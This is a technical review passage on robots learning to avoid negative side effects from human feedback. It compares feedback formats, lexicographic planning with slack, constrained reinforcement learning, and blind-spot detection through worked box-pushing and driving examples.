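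If two actions are equally safe or equally harmful, the owner chooses between them at random, but the agent still labels the chosen action safe and the other harmful. When the owner compares "up" with "down", the action not chosen gets a penalty of 10 even though both are harmless. Three of the six possible pairs of actions beside the rug consist of two harmless actions, so half of all possible rankings in this state produce a false label. On open floor, where all four actions are harmless, every ranking does. When both actions cross a rug, the agent labels one of them safe.

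Metz and colleagues avoid this by treating a comparison as purely relative. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers a to b is

P(a ≻ b) = exp(β r(a)) / (exp(β r(a)) + exp(β r(b))).

Here r is the reward that the agent is learning, and β measures how consistently people choose the better option. The agent adjusts r to make the answers it has received as probable as possible. If the owner picks "up" over "down" half the time, the best fit is r(up) = r(down), so random choices between equally good options cancel out and neither is penalized.

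Their experiments compare stretches of behaviour up to 50 steps long and leave out pairs whose results are almost equal. They also treat corrections as comparisons. In the box example, the owner's "up" would mean only that "up" is better than "right", so the agent would conclude nothing about "down" or "left".

With this approach, the agent no longer gets an absolute judgement. Adding the same amount to r(a) and r(b) leaves the probability unchanged, so the agent cannot tell from comparisons within one state whether both actions are harmless or both are harmful. It needs to know which is the case when it has to weigh a dirty rug against a longer route.

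### Gaze

Gaze requires no deliberate answer from the person. In the 2024 version of their paper, Anand and Saisubramanian have the agent record where a person looks and compare this with the outcomes of its actions. If an outcome lies in the average direction of the person's gaze, the agent labels the action acceptable. Otherwise, it labels the action unacceptable. They used recordings of people playing the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road.

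People look where they want to go, but they also look at things that worry them. An owner who stares at the rug as the box approaches may be hoping that the robot will stop, but under the rule the agent would label "right" as acceptable. If the owner is looking out of the window, the agent may label a harmless action as harmful.

*Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) gives the rule some support, since some participants frowned or looked away when a robot made a mistake. But participants varied noticeably in how expressive they were, and some gave contradictory signals. Anand and Saisubramanian omit gaze from the list of formats in their 2026 version.

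### The formats side by side

The third column of the table gives the penalties the agent would record for "up", "down", "left" and "right", in that order, when it is beside the rug. The true penalties are 0, 0, 0 and 5. A dash means the action gets no label. The first four rows assume one query per action. The row for annotated corrections assumes that actions of unknown severity count as severe.

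| Format | Information given | Penalties recorded | Severity conveyed | Built-in error | Presence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | A number for one action | 0, 0, 0, 5 | Exact | None, if people can give exact numbers | For each query |
| Strict approval | Yes or no for one action | 0, 0, 0, 10 | No | Mild harm counts as severe | For each query |
| Lenient approval | Yes or no for one action | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Only whether harm is severe | Mild harm counts as harmless | For each query |
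| Annotated approval | Yes or no, with severity | 0, 0, 0, 5 | Mild or severe | None, if two levels of harm are enough | For each query |
| Correction | A better action than the robot's | 0, 10, 10, 10 | No | Harmless alternatives count as harmful; the least harmful action counts as harmless | Throughout the run |
| Annotated correction | A better action, with the severity of the robot's | 0, 10, 10, 5 | For the robot's action only | As for corrections | Throughout the run |
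| Demonstration | An acceptable action or route | –, –, –, 10 | No | Harmless differences count as harm; no labels away from the route | During the demonstration |
| Ranking ("up" over "down") | The safer of two actions | 0, 10, –, – | No | One of two equal actions gets a false label | For each query |
| Gaze | Where the person looks | –, –, –, 0 or 10 | No | Looking at a danger counts as approval | While the robot records gaze |

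None of these formats lets the owner give a reason. In what Metz and colleagues call descriptive feedback, a person assigns a value to a whole kind of situation, such as pushing a box across a rug, instead of judging one action in one place. A single answer could cover every rug in the house. In their experiments, a program produced the descriptions by grouping similar situations and averaging the reward in each group, so we don't yet know how well people would choose the groups. An owner who described the problem too broadly, as "pushing boxes", would stop the robot from doing its job.

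## From answers to changed behaviour

After a round of feedback, the robot has penalties for some actions on some squares of one room. It still has to estimate the penalties everywhere else and find a route that accounts for them. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein proposed a method for both steps in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) and extended it in 2022. The new plan gives completing the task priority over avoiding side effects.

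### Predicting the penalties

The prediction model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are averaged. Each tree sorts the labelled actions into groups using simple questions, such as whether the robot is pushing the box, and assigns each group a number. The trees differ because each is trained on a different random sample of the labels. To choose the forest's settings, Saisubramanian and colleagues train on two thirds of the labels and test on the remaining third, repeating this until each third has been used for testing. They keep the settings with the smallest mean squared error.

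In the box problem, the grid has 225 squares, but the two features that the forest uses have only six combinations (three types of surface, with or without the box). A few well-chosen answers can therefore determine the penalty for the whole room, provided the state records the surface type.

Averaging also reduces the effect of false labels. Suppose that corrections have left a fifth of the labels for pushing the box over bare floor at 10, when all of them should be 0. If the forest uses only the two features, it will predict a penalty of about 2 for each such move. The direct route has 10 moves, three of them on the rug, so its predicted penalty is 7 × 2 + 3 × 10 = 44. The 14-move detour's is still lower, at 14 × 2 = 28. The direct route would have the lower predicted penalty only if more than about 43% of the bare-floor labels were false.

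Anand and Saisubramanian instead train the forest to predict one of their three severity labels, then convert that label to a penalty. The forest picks the label that most of its trees favour, so if a fifth of the labels for bare floor were false, its prediction there would probably not change.

### Slack and how to calculate it

The agent adds the predicted penalty to its otherwise unchanged model as a second reward function. The objectives are ordered lexicographically, which in the strict form means that the second matters only between options that do equally well on the first. The robot would then consider the rug only when choosing between equally fast routes, and would never take a slower route to avoid it.

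Slack relaxes the order. It is the largest loss in expected task reward, written δ, that the agent may accept in order to reduce side effects. The user can choose it, or the agent can calculate the smallest value that avoids side effects altogether:

1. Find the best policy for the task alone and record its expected reward from the starting state.
2. Remove every action that has a side effect.
3. Find the best policy for the task with the actions that remain.
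4. Take the difference between the two expected rewards. This is δ.
5. If no remaining policy completes the task, the side effect is unavoidable and δ is infinite.

To apply this to the box, we need a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. A cost that arises t moves from now counts for γᵗ times its face value. If each move costs 1, a route of n moves has a discounted cost of

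1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

The simulations use γ = 0.95. The table gives the costs for the box robot, including two plans that become relevant below.

| Plan | Moves | Discounted cost | Loss compared with the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route over the rug | 10 | 8.03 | 0 |
| One step sideways, then the quickest way to the goal | 12 | 9.19 | 1.17 |
| Detour around the rug | 14 | 10.25 | 2.22 |
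| Never arriving | No limit | 20.00 | 11.97 |

The best policy for the task has a cost of 8.03. With the rug-crossing actions removed, the best policy is the detour, which has a cost of 10.25, so δ is about 2.22. A smaller δ would not work, because step 3 would have returned a harmless policy with a lower cost if one existed.

The calculation assumes exact knowledge of which actions have side effects. In a real home, the robot has only the forest's predictions. If the forest predicts a penalty of 2 for every move on bare floor, as in the example above, a robot that removes every action with a predicted penalty above zero cannot push the box anywhere. It would then classify the side effect as unavoidable, even though the detour has no side effects. Somebody would have to set a threshold below which a predicted penalty counts as zero.

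If δ is infinite, the agent can't use that value, because a robot with unlimited slack could keep the rug clean by never delivering the box. The user has to set the slack in that case, and also when the calculated value is more than they will tolerate. In their experiments with unavoidable side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues set it to 15% of the task's expected cost, because the calculated slack in their other problems was usually no higher. The detour in the table needs about 28%, so 15% is not a safe default for other rooms.

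### Is the calculated slack enough?

The planner has to turn the slack into a limit on what the robot may do in each state. The 2022 paper uses a rule from Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. When the agent plans for the second objective, it may choose only from the set

A₂(s) = {a ∈ A : maxₐ′ Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η}, where η = (1 − γ)δ.

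A is the set of all actions, and Q₁(s, a) is the expected discounted task reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then does whatever is best for the task. The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s. The difference is how much of this reward the agent loses by choosing a instead of the best action, and η is the most it may lose in any one state.

The factor (1 − γ) keeps the agent's total loss within the slack, δ. In the worst case the rule allows, the agent gives up the full η at every step forever, and its total loss is η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = δ.

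For the box robot, η = 0.05 × 2.22, or about 0.11. Suppose the direct route is a straight line and the detour begins with a step to the side. After that step, the quickest way to the goal is to step back and cross the rug, which makes 12 moves in all. The step therefore loses 1.17, about ten times the allowed loss, so the robot goes straight over the rug. Starting the detour later doesn't help, because the loss from a sideways step grows as the robot gets closer to the goal.

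The problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers either. Suppose the shortest route has n moves and the harmless one has m. Then η is γⁿ − γᵐ, which is always less than γⁿ, but an action that adds just one move to the shortest route already loses γⁿ. As long as every move costs the same and none of them fails, the rule with the calculated slack lets the robot choose only among the shortest routes.

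The driving simulation has the same problem. The penalty per move is 2 for driving slowly instead of 1, so slowing down for a puddle adds 1 to the total penalty if the car can choose its speed at each move. With three puddles on the way, δ is at most 3 and η at most 0.15, so the rule would forbid the car from slowing down.

The paper's claim that the calculated slack is sufficient is therefore correct for the policy as a whole, since some harmless policy loses no more than δ. But a planner using the per-state rule may not find this policy. In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein argue that such rules generally restrict the available actions too much, and that the result can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. On one of their simulated racetracks, the per-state method gave up no time to improve the lower-ranked objectives,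 although its results on those objectives were not significantly worse.

In the experiments by Saisubramanian and colleagues, penalties tended to fall and the task cost rose only slightly when the slack was raised from 40% to 100% of the calculated value. That would be hard to explain if their planner had applied the formula literally to reliable moves of equal cost. It may have applied the slack to the whole route, or the simulated moves may sometimes have failed, which would allow smaller losses. The results are still evidence that ranked planning with slack can work, but anyone who implements the method from the published formula should check whether the robot ever leaves the shortest route.

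### Applying the slack to the whole route

One possible fix is to drop the factor (1 − γ) and set η = δ. Wray and colleagues say that their bound can be relaxed in practice. With η at 2.22, the robot is allowed to take the sideways step. But it is also allowed to take any other step, because no single move on the grid adds more than two moves to the shortest route, and two extra moves always lose less than 2. The robot could then push the box back and forth over bare floor forever, which dirties nothing but loses 11.97, more than five times the slack.

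Saisubramanian and colleagues break ties in favour of the task, so their robot would choose the detour, which is as clean as wandering. Tie-breaking wouldn't help if the rug ran from wall to wall, because never reaching the goal would then be cleaner than crossing the rug. This kind of failure has occurred in practice. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that earlier methods for learning with ranked objectives could fail to reach the goal.

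Miura and colleagues instead apply the limit to the total expected task cost from the starting state. Their agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected penalty among those whose total cost is within δ of the minimum. For the box robot, the detour adds exactly δ to the cost, so it is allowed and the planner finds it.

They also leave out discounting, and this makes the slack easier to understand. The detour then needs a slack of four moves, and no finite slack permits the robot to never arrive, because it would make infinitely many moves. With discounting, the meaning of a given slack changes with the length of the task. If the shortest route has 50 moves and γ is 0.95, never arriving adds only about 1.5 to the discounted number of moves. A slack of 2.22, which allows a four-move detour on the short trip, would therefore allow the robot to abandon the long one.

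A drawback of limiting the loss over the whole route is that the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose the owner allows a discounted slack of only 1.11, half of what the detour needs, and there are no other routes. The robot can take the detour on half its runs and cross the rug on the other half. Its average loss is then within the limit, and the expected penalty is half that of always crossing. An owner may well find this behaviour baffling, and the rug still gets dirty. A planner can consider only policies that don't randomize, but finding the best of these is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

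### Ranking compared with adding

Anand and Saisubramanian use a weighted sum, which needs no slack. In their experiments both weights are 1, so one point of penalty counts as much as one move. Ignoring discounting, the direct route totals 10 + 30 = 40 and the detour totals 14. The robot would take a detour of up to 39 moves to avoid the rug.

The robot has no limit on how much longer the task may take, and the outcome depends on the weights. In their outdoor navigation simulation, where side effects were unavoidable, the average cost of reaching the goal rose from about 36 to 49. Whether that is too much depends on whether one point of damaged grass is worth one move. Saisubramanian and colleagues prefer ranking partly because the two objectives often have different units, such as minutes of delay and the cost of cleaning a rug, and finding suitable weights takes a lot of tuning. An owner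 would probably find it easier to allow the robot four extra moves than to decide that a dirty square is worth 2.5 moves.

Weighting the objectives also rules out some sensible choices, whatever the weights are. Suppose the robot has a third route of 12 moves that crosses two squares of rug, for a penalty of 20. An owner who can spare only two extra moves would want this route, and a planner that ranks the objectives and considers single routes would choose it. No weight w on the penalty selects it, because it beats the direct route only if w is more than 0.2 and the detour only if w is less than 0.1. Wray and colleagues prove a similar result, but their proof uses a ranking that changes from one part of the world to another.

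A weighted sum does better when the harm is small. The ranked planner reduces side effects as far as the slack allows, however small the benefit. If crossing the rug carried a total penalty of 0.3 instead of 30, it would still make four extra moves to avoid it, while a planner with both weights at 1 would go straight across. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this with an example in which raising the slack from 25% to 50% of the task's value reduces the penalty by only three units. The planner would still use the extra slack, although many users would think the reduction too small to justify it. This seems tolerable for a household robot, since the waste can't exceed the slack.

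### Why serious harm cannot come second

Suppose a person is asleep where the rug was, and the owner has allowed the robot three extra moves. Going around the person takes at least four. A robot that ranks the task first will then drive into the person, because every harmless route exceeds that limit.

Raising the penalty for hitting the person doesn't help, because the planner uses penalties only to choose between policies already within the slack. It makes the same choice whether the penalty is 10 or 10 million. A larger slack would help in this room, but not in one where the detour exceeds even that slack. The method is therefore unsuitable for safety-critical harm, even if the agent has learned the penalties perfectly.

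In a weighted sum, a penalty of 10 million would keep the robot away from the sleeper in this example. But with any finite penalty, the robot will accept a small enough risk to save time. If each extra move subtracts 1 from the reward, the robot will save a move whenever the chance of hitting somebody is below one in 10 million. Some people would accept this, as they accept small risks whenever they drive. Others hold that no amount of saved time justifies any risk of serious injury. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which a single reward number can't represent an agent's preferences, and two numbers in a fixed order of priority are needed.

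Safety can also come first and the task second. In the driving simulation by Wray and colleagues, the car ranks travel time first while the driver is alert, but allows 10 seconds of slack so that it can favour roads on which it can drive itself. Once the driver is tired, it ranks the effort of manual driving first. Wray and colleagues also point out that a strict order can be too rigid, since it rules out accepting a minimal risk for a large saving. A robot that strictly puts safety first may never move, because almost any movement near people carries some risk.

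Another option is to set a cap on harm and do the task as well as possible within it. Poupart (2025), in lecture slides on constrained reinforcement learning, gives the basic form as

maximize E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ β,

where rₜ is the task reward at step t, cₜ is the harm at that step and β is the cap. The type of cap matters a great deal. A limit of 0.1 on expected harm permits a 1% chance of a harm of 10 (leaving discounting aside). For a serious injury, it makes more sense to limit the probability that harm ever exceeds a threshold, or to forbid the harm at every step, which Poupart also lists.

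If the cap is too tight, no policy satisfies it and the agent has no plan. Miura and colleagues count this as a disadvantage of constraints, and it is one when the side effect is a dirty rug, because the owner still wants the box moved. But when the alternative is driving into somebody, having no plan is the right result, and the robot should stop and ask for help. Earlier work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, which Saisubramanian and colleagues review, takes this approach. The agent first looks for a plan that leaves alone every feature it is unsure about changing. If there is none, it asks a person which features it may alter, and if the side effects are unavoidable, it stops.

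## How the feedback formats compare in experiments

In simulations of box pushing and driving, agents needed fewer answers to learn to avoid side effects when those answers were corrections. Saisubramanian and colleagues reported this in 2022, after comparing five forms of human feedback and three forms of exploration. The result is early, as they published the first version of the comparison in 2020, and a program gave all the answers in place of people. Later experiments support parts of their ranking of the formats, but other parts change with the task, how strict the person giving feedback is and how researchers measure success.

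### The box-pushing and driving tests

The researchers built five versions of each problem on 15-by-15 grids. They varied the box's starting position and the location of the harmful surfaces in the box problem, and the start, goal, puddles and pedestrians in the driving problem. The driving agent receives a penalty of 10 for splashing a pedestrian and 5 for driving fast through any other puddle.

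Each agent had a budget of up to 7,000 queries. It then trained its forest on the answers, planned again with the calculated slack and carried out the task. The researchers averaged the penalties over 100 trials of planning and execution. They compared the results with those of an agent that never asks, which does the most harm, and an agent that knows the true penalties, which does the least.

| Format | When the agent could avoid harm | When it could not (box pushing only) |
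|---|---|---|
| Corrections | Low penalties with the fewest samples | Similar |
| Exact penalties | Large reduction by 500 queries | Similar |
| Strict approval | Large reduction by 500 queries | Weaker |
| Lenient approval | Mild harm remained | Similar |
| Demonstrations | Better than never asking, but more data did not always help | As good as the other formats |

Lenient approval did worse than strict approval in the first column because the agent never hears about mild harm.

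Strict approval has the opposite weakness, which matters when every route does some harm. Suppose one route crosses three squares of a mildly sensitive rug and another crosses two squares of a very sensitive one. The true penalties are 15 and 20, so the first route is better. But strict approval gives every harmful move a penalty of 10, so the agent records 30 for the first route and 20 for the second, and chooses the second. An agent that learned from lenient approval would record 0 and 20 and choose correctly.

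Demonstrations gave the agent too few examples of harmful actions. They also failed when the demonstrated route was longer than the slack allowed. If the owner takes the box around the edge of the room in 20 moves but the robot is allowed only 14, the robot learns what to avoid but can't follow the owner's route.

It is less clear why demonstrations caught up when harm was unavoidable. One possible reason is that even an agent with perfect knowledge dirties some rug in those rooms, which narrows the gap between the best and worst results and makes the formats look more alike.

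The researchers also tested a version of Krakovna and colleagues' penalty for changing the world. It performed poorly at every budget when the agent had to learn about side effects from queries, but sometimes came close to the best possible result when the agent had perfect knowledge of them. This is weak evidence against the original method, because the researchers had to alter it to fit their problem.

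### Exploration in a simulator

The three exploring agents received the exact penalty from a simulator after each action, rather than asking anyone. They took a random action with a probability of 0.1 (conservative), 0.5 (moderate) or 0.9 (radical) and otherwise followed the primary policy.

All three learned to reduce side effects within a reasonable number of episodes (attempts at the task). In the box problems with unavoidable harm, they did as well as the agent that asked people for exact penalties. The amount of exploration made little difference.

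The budgets of the two approaches aren't comparable, because the researchers counted exploration in episodes and human feedback in answers. A hundred episodes of ten moves each would supply about 1,000 exact penalties. Someone also has to program the simulator's penalties, so the result is useful mainly as a check on the learning method. It shows that an agent can learn enough from the places it passes through while attempting its task.

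### Which situations each format covers

Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute many of the differences to sampling bias. Learning programs are normally designed on the assumption that their examples are independent draws from the situations they will face later. Random questions about single actions come close to this, but corrections, demonstrations and exploration produce examples that cluster along a few routes, because each state in a run follows from the one before.

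The researchers mapped how often each method collected information about each part of the driving world. Approval and exact penalties, which rely on random questions, covered the largest area, and the researchers credit this for the two methods' better performance. Exploration covered the smallest area, mostly around the agent's usual route, but still worked. The researchers say this area is often the one that matters for the task, so learning about it can be enough.

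An agent seems to learn quickly if its examples include the harmful actions it would otherwise take. This explanation is simpler than wide coverage, which can't fully explain the results, and it fits more of them.

Suppose a square rug covers nine of the 225 squares in the room, and three of the ten moves on the direct route cross it. If the robot asks about random states, and it has the box in half of them, about one question in 50 concerns carrying the box over the rug. If a person instead watches the robot carry the box along the direct route, three of the ten moves show this, so relevant examples are about 15 times as common.

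The way the researchers count feedback may also favor corrections. They define the budget as the number of queries or of feedback signals from the person. If only interruptions count as signals, the moves that a person watches and lets pass don't count toward the budget, even though the agent labels each of them as acceptable.

Repeating a demonstration of the detour a hundred times doesn't help, because the box never touches the rug. This explains why a larger budget did not reliably improve the results.

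Corrections also leave gaps, because the person watches only the primary policy. If the detour crosses a doormat that the direct route never touches, nobody will have corrected the robot there, and it may avoid one side effect by causing another. This probably didn't happen often in the simulation, which had only three types of surface. The risk would be greater in a furnished house, where somebody would have to watch the new route too.

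### What 500 queries means

The figure of 500 queries depends heavily on how little the agents had to learn, so it is not an estimate of how many questions a household would have to answer.

In the box problem, the forest had to distinguish only six cases, two of which carried a penalty. In the driving problem, the features were speed, the presence of a puddle and the presence of a pedestrian. Each had two values, which gave eight cases, and again only two carried a penalty.

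500 queries amount to about 83 per case in the box problem and 62 in the driving problem. If the agent had known that nothing else mattered, six well-chosen questions would have been enough for the box problem and eight for the driving problem. Random questions are wasteful because most are about harmless cases. In the room with the nine-square rug, the robot would need about 150 random questions to have a 95% chance of asking at least once about a box on the rug. After 500 questions, it would have about ten examples of that case.

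If the four moves are the robot's only actions, one room has about 1,800 possible questions, one for each pair of state and action (225 squares, with and without the box, and four moves in each). Five hundred queries would cover more than a quarter of them. A budget of 7,000 different questions would exceed that total, so it only makes sense if it is spread over several rooms.

The number of questions needed depends more on the number of cases than on the size of the room. A room four times as large, with the same three surfaces in the same proportions, would need about the same number of random questions. But each extra yes-or-no feature that might matter doubles the number of cases. Ten such features produce 1,024 cases, and if all were equally common, 500 random questions would miss about 61% of them.

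A forest can predict the penalty for a case that wasn't in its training data, as long as the agent's state records the relevant features and there are only a few of them. For example, with enough varied examples, it can learn that boxes dirty rugs whatever the colour of the walls. If the harm depends on a rare combination, such as a wet box on a wool rug, it needs examples of that combination.

### A later test of the same formats

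Anand and Saisubramanian compared individual feedback formats again in 2024, in three new simulated worlds. In the first, a robot crossing a city can damage grass, especially where there are puddles. In the second, it can break vases. In the third, it pushes a box through hazard zones and can avoid the side effect by wrapping the box first.

Corrections again reduced side effects with the least feedback. Demonstrations and ranking were less effective, though the earlier study had not included ranking. Approval needed more samples.

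The agreement is encouraging because several details had changed. The agent added the task reward and the penalty instead of ranking them, and in the vase world its moves failed 20% of the time. The simulated person was also less rigid. It chose among the safe actions in a state at random, with probabilities that favoured those with better prospects:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), summed over all safe actions b in s.

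Here Q(s, a) is the expected result of taking action a in state s. So the action given as a correction was always safe, but not always the best one.

However, the new worlds were no more complex than the old ones. The relevant features had three valid combinations in the city, three in the vase world and four in the box world. Saisubramanian also worked on both studies, and both convert answers into labels in much the same way. The second study shows that the advantage of corrections is not limited to one pair of simulations, but it gives little evidence of how well corrections would work in a complicated home.

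The studies had different results on how much severity matters. In the 2022 study, strict approval performed worse when harm was unavoidable because it can't distinguish mild harm from severe harm. But in the 2024 study, approval and annotated approval performed about equally well, even though side effects were unavoidable in two of the three worlds. Asking people for the severity of each harmful action may therefore be worthwhile only in some environments.

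### Learning where to ask for help

An agent can also use feedback to learn when it should hand a decision to a person. Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied this in 2018 with agents trained in a simplified simulation of the world they later acted in. In one of their examples, a self-driving car that has never encountered emergency vehicles mistakes an ambulance for a large white car and keeps driving.

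They call a state, as the agent sees it, a blind spot if the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to it. The agent can't fix this by learning a different action for that state, because it should pull over for the ambulance and keep going for the white car, but it can learn to ask what to do.

The feedback in these experiments is harder to interpret than in the box problem. A single "unacceptable" label proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels proves that it is safe. If one in ten of the vehicles that look like a large white car is an ambulance, ten encounters in a row still have a 35% chance of going well.

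To deal with this, the agent estimates how often each kind of label misleads it and uses these estimates to judge each state. On randomly chosen states, this method worked much better than a majority vote, which classifies almost every state as safe because acceptable labels are so common. On demonstrations by a lenient person, the method did no better than the vote.

The next table shows how accurately agents found blind spots in parts of the fruit-catching game they had no labels for. The measure is the F1-score, which is high only if the agent finds most of the blind spots and raises few false alarms. A perfect score is 1. The strict person accepts only the best action.

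| Source of labels | Strict person | Lenient person |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of the agent's action in random states | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| The person's own action in random states | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Demonstrations with a review afterwards | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |

Random states gave by far the best results, though Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider them an unrealistic way to collect feedback from people. Among the more natural forms, corrections did clearly better than the others only when the person was lenient.

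A supervisor's tolerance can matter as much as the feedback format they use. A strict supervisor redirects the agent whenever it leaves the best route, so a corrected run passes through nearly the same states as a demonstration. A lenient one lets the agent get close to danger before stepping in, and the labels from those moments are more informative.

### Asking sometimes, always or never

The researchers then let the agents act and ask for help whenever they predicted a blind spot. One test used a variation of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between pipes. Some pipes are copper and cause dangerous winds, so the bird should approach them low, but the agent can't tell copper from steel. The agent loses 100 points if it flies high near a copper pipe.

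| Agent | Reward, strict person | Decisions on which it asked | Reward, lenient person | Decisions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Learned from demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Learned from reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Learned from corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |

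With a lenient person, the agent that learned from corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking on only 14% of its decisions. The agent that learned from ordinary demonstrations asked more often but closed 39%. The agent that learned from reviewed demonstrations did worse than one that never asks, because the review had labelled the early part of each approach as safe, so the agent flew high.

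Selective asking was a large improvement, but the agents were still far from safe. An average of −125.44 means they lost more than the 100 points of a full mistake. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much it is worth to avoid a question. In a run of 100 decisions, the agent trained on corrections would ask 86 fewer questions than one that always asks, and would lose about 138 points of reward. Always asking would then be better unless avoiding a question is worth more than about 1.6 points.

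These agents gave equal weight to needless questions and missed blind spots. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that a lower threshold for asking would raise the reward but lead to more questions, which would make sense wherever mistakes are serious. The results in the table therefore reflect one possible compromise between reward and the number of questions, and the designers of a real system could choose another.

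Corrections didn't always give the best results. In the fruit-catching game with a lenient supervisor, the agent trained on corrections earned less than the agent trained on ordinary demonstrations, although it also asked for help less often. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* that the supervisor steered the agent away from dangerous fruit before it got very close, so the agent received no labels for many of the most dangerous positions. If a round started in one of them, the agent hadn't learned that it should move.

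A supervisor who prevents accidents well can therefore keep the agent from learning what an accident looks like. To fix this, the researchers had the agent estimate which states it would have reached without the interruption and extend the label to them. This improved the results for corrections.

The same study found that imperfect behaviour can be more informative than perfect behaviour. Suboptimal demonstrations covered a wider variety of states, and the agent became better at separating safe areas from dangerous ones. When the agent's own policy was suboptimal, it flagged more states and became more cautious. With both imperfections, it did as well as before and occasionally better. But these were imperfections in how the demonstrator and the agent played, so the finding doesn't show that wrong judgements about harm would be equally useful.

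### Feedback about ordinary tasks

Metz and colleagues made the broadest of these comparisons in 2025, but they did not study side effects. Their agents had to learn the task itself from feedback, without a reward function to start from. Of the ten simulated environments, six had bodies of various shapes learning to move, three involved driving and one used a robot arm.

The researchers compared six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and preferences between descriptions. They used a program to generate 10,000 pieces of each type, and repeated this five times. Because they used the same large amount of every type, the study shows what agents can learn from plentiful feedback, but not which type works best when feedback is scarce.

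Descriptions and preferences between descriptions generally gave the best results, though demonstrations were best for swimming. Agents trained on some types of feedback matched an expert agent in three environments, but in others, such as the swimming and four-legged walking tasks, agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

Descriptions may have succeeded largely because each simulated description summarized many exact rewards. A person who says that pushing boxes over rugs is bad gives much less information.

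The simulated corrections were also generous. A program replaced a stretch of behaviour, up to 50 steps long, with an expert's version and kept the replacement only if it scored higher, whereas an owner who tells the robot to go up instead of right corrects one step. Because "correction" means different things in the two cases, the absence of a clear advantage for corrections in this study doesn't contradict the results for side effects.

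Metz and colleagues also added errors to the feedback. The rewards learned from ratings and comparisons became noticeably less accurate, while those learned from descriptions changed little. Moderate errors sometimes improved the agent's performance, especially with corrections. The researchers suspect that the errors mostly affected pairs of nearly equal quality, which made the agent rely more on clear differences.

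Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, offer more evidence that corrections can be useful without being perfect. In their method, a person looks at a recorded stretch of behaviour, picks a state and names a better action, or says nothing if every action was good. Training then pushes the agent's estimate Q(s, a) towards satisfying

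Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a) + C for every other action a,

where a* is the correction and C is a fixed margin. This treats every alternative as worse than the correction, much as the rule for the box robot does. The difference is that the agent also keeps learning from an approximate reward for the task, which can outweigh a bad correction.

In Atari games and simulated highway driving, the combination worked better than either source alone. Jiang and colleagues used real as well as simulated people, which is rare among these studies. Like Metz and colleagues, they aimed at good performance on the task rather than at avoiding side effects. But an agent that avoids side effects also has a task reward to learn from, so the approach might work there too.

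### Where the results agree

The most consistent result is that corrections teach an agent more than the same number of demonstrations. This held in both studies of side effects and in the Flappy Bird experiment. These studies aren't independent, though, because Saisubramanian co-wrote both studies of side effects, and Kamar worked on the 2022 comparison and the blind-spot research. The fruit-catching game is a clear exception, and when feedback on ordinary tasks was plentiful, the ranking of the formats varied between environments.

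There is broader agreement that an accurate model doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In the fruit-catching game, the agent that had learned from a lenient person's demonstrations identified blind spots poorly, but its false alarms kept it out of danger. Metz and colleagues found only a weak link between the accuracy of a learned reward and the agent's eventual performance. In a task with a simulated humanoid, agents came close to expert performance with learned rewards that were little like the true one. In the four-legged task, the agents did poorly even though the learned rewards were accurate.

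Tests of a feedback method should measure the harm the agent does after learning, as the studies of side effects did. A model of penalties can be wrong about most of a room without consequence if the robot never goes there, but one wrong penalty at the edge of a rug can be enough for the robot to ruin the rug.

The value of random questions depends more on the set-up. They gave the most accurate maps of blind spots, and they worked well for side effects once the budget reached 500. But both results come from small worlds, where random questions soon reach every kind of situation. In a large world where harm is rare, the agent would mostly learn that harmless actions are harmless.

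The ranking also depends on whether a program or a real person gives the feedback. In both studies of side effects, the simulated person stepped in at exactly the harmful move and always named a safe alternative if there was one. The people in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues were much less precise. A late interruption can mislabel several moves, while a mistaken answer to an approval question affects only one. Corrections may therefore lose more of their advantage than approval does when real people give the feedback.

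## Where correction by feedback fails

An agent can learn about side effects only in terms of its own states and actions. If its state leaves out whatever makes an action harmful, the agent can't learn what to avoid, even from perfectly accurate feedback. Feedback also achieves little when every available plan does harm, or when the harm comes from a series of actions that are each acceptable alone.

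### When the agent lacks the feature that matters

Suppose the box robot can't sense surfaces, so the forest that predicts its penalties knows only whether it is pushing the box. The owner can see the rug, and reports a penalty of 10 for every push across it and 0 for every other push. If 20% of the pushes do harm, the forest receives contradictory answers about what looks like a single kind of action. It has to make one prediction, x, for all of them. The mean squared error is

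0.2(10 − x)² + 0.8(0 − x)²,

which is smallest when x = 2.

The robot therefore predicts a penalty of 2 for every push. This adds up to 20 for the 10 pushes on the direct route and 28 for the 14 on the detour, so it prefers to cross the rug. More answers only make the estimate of 2 more precise. A forest that picks the most common label, like Anand and Saisubramanian's, would predict no harm, because four out of five labels mark pushing as harmless.

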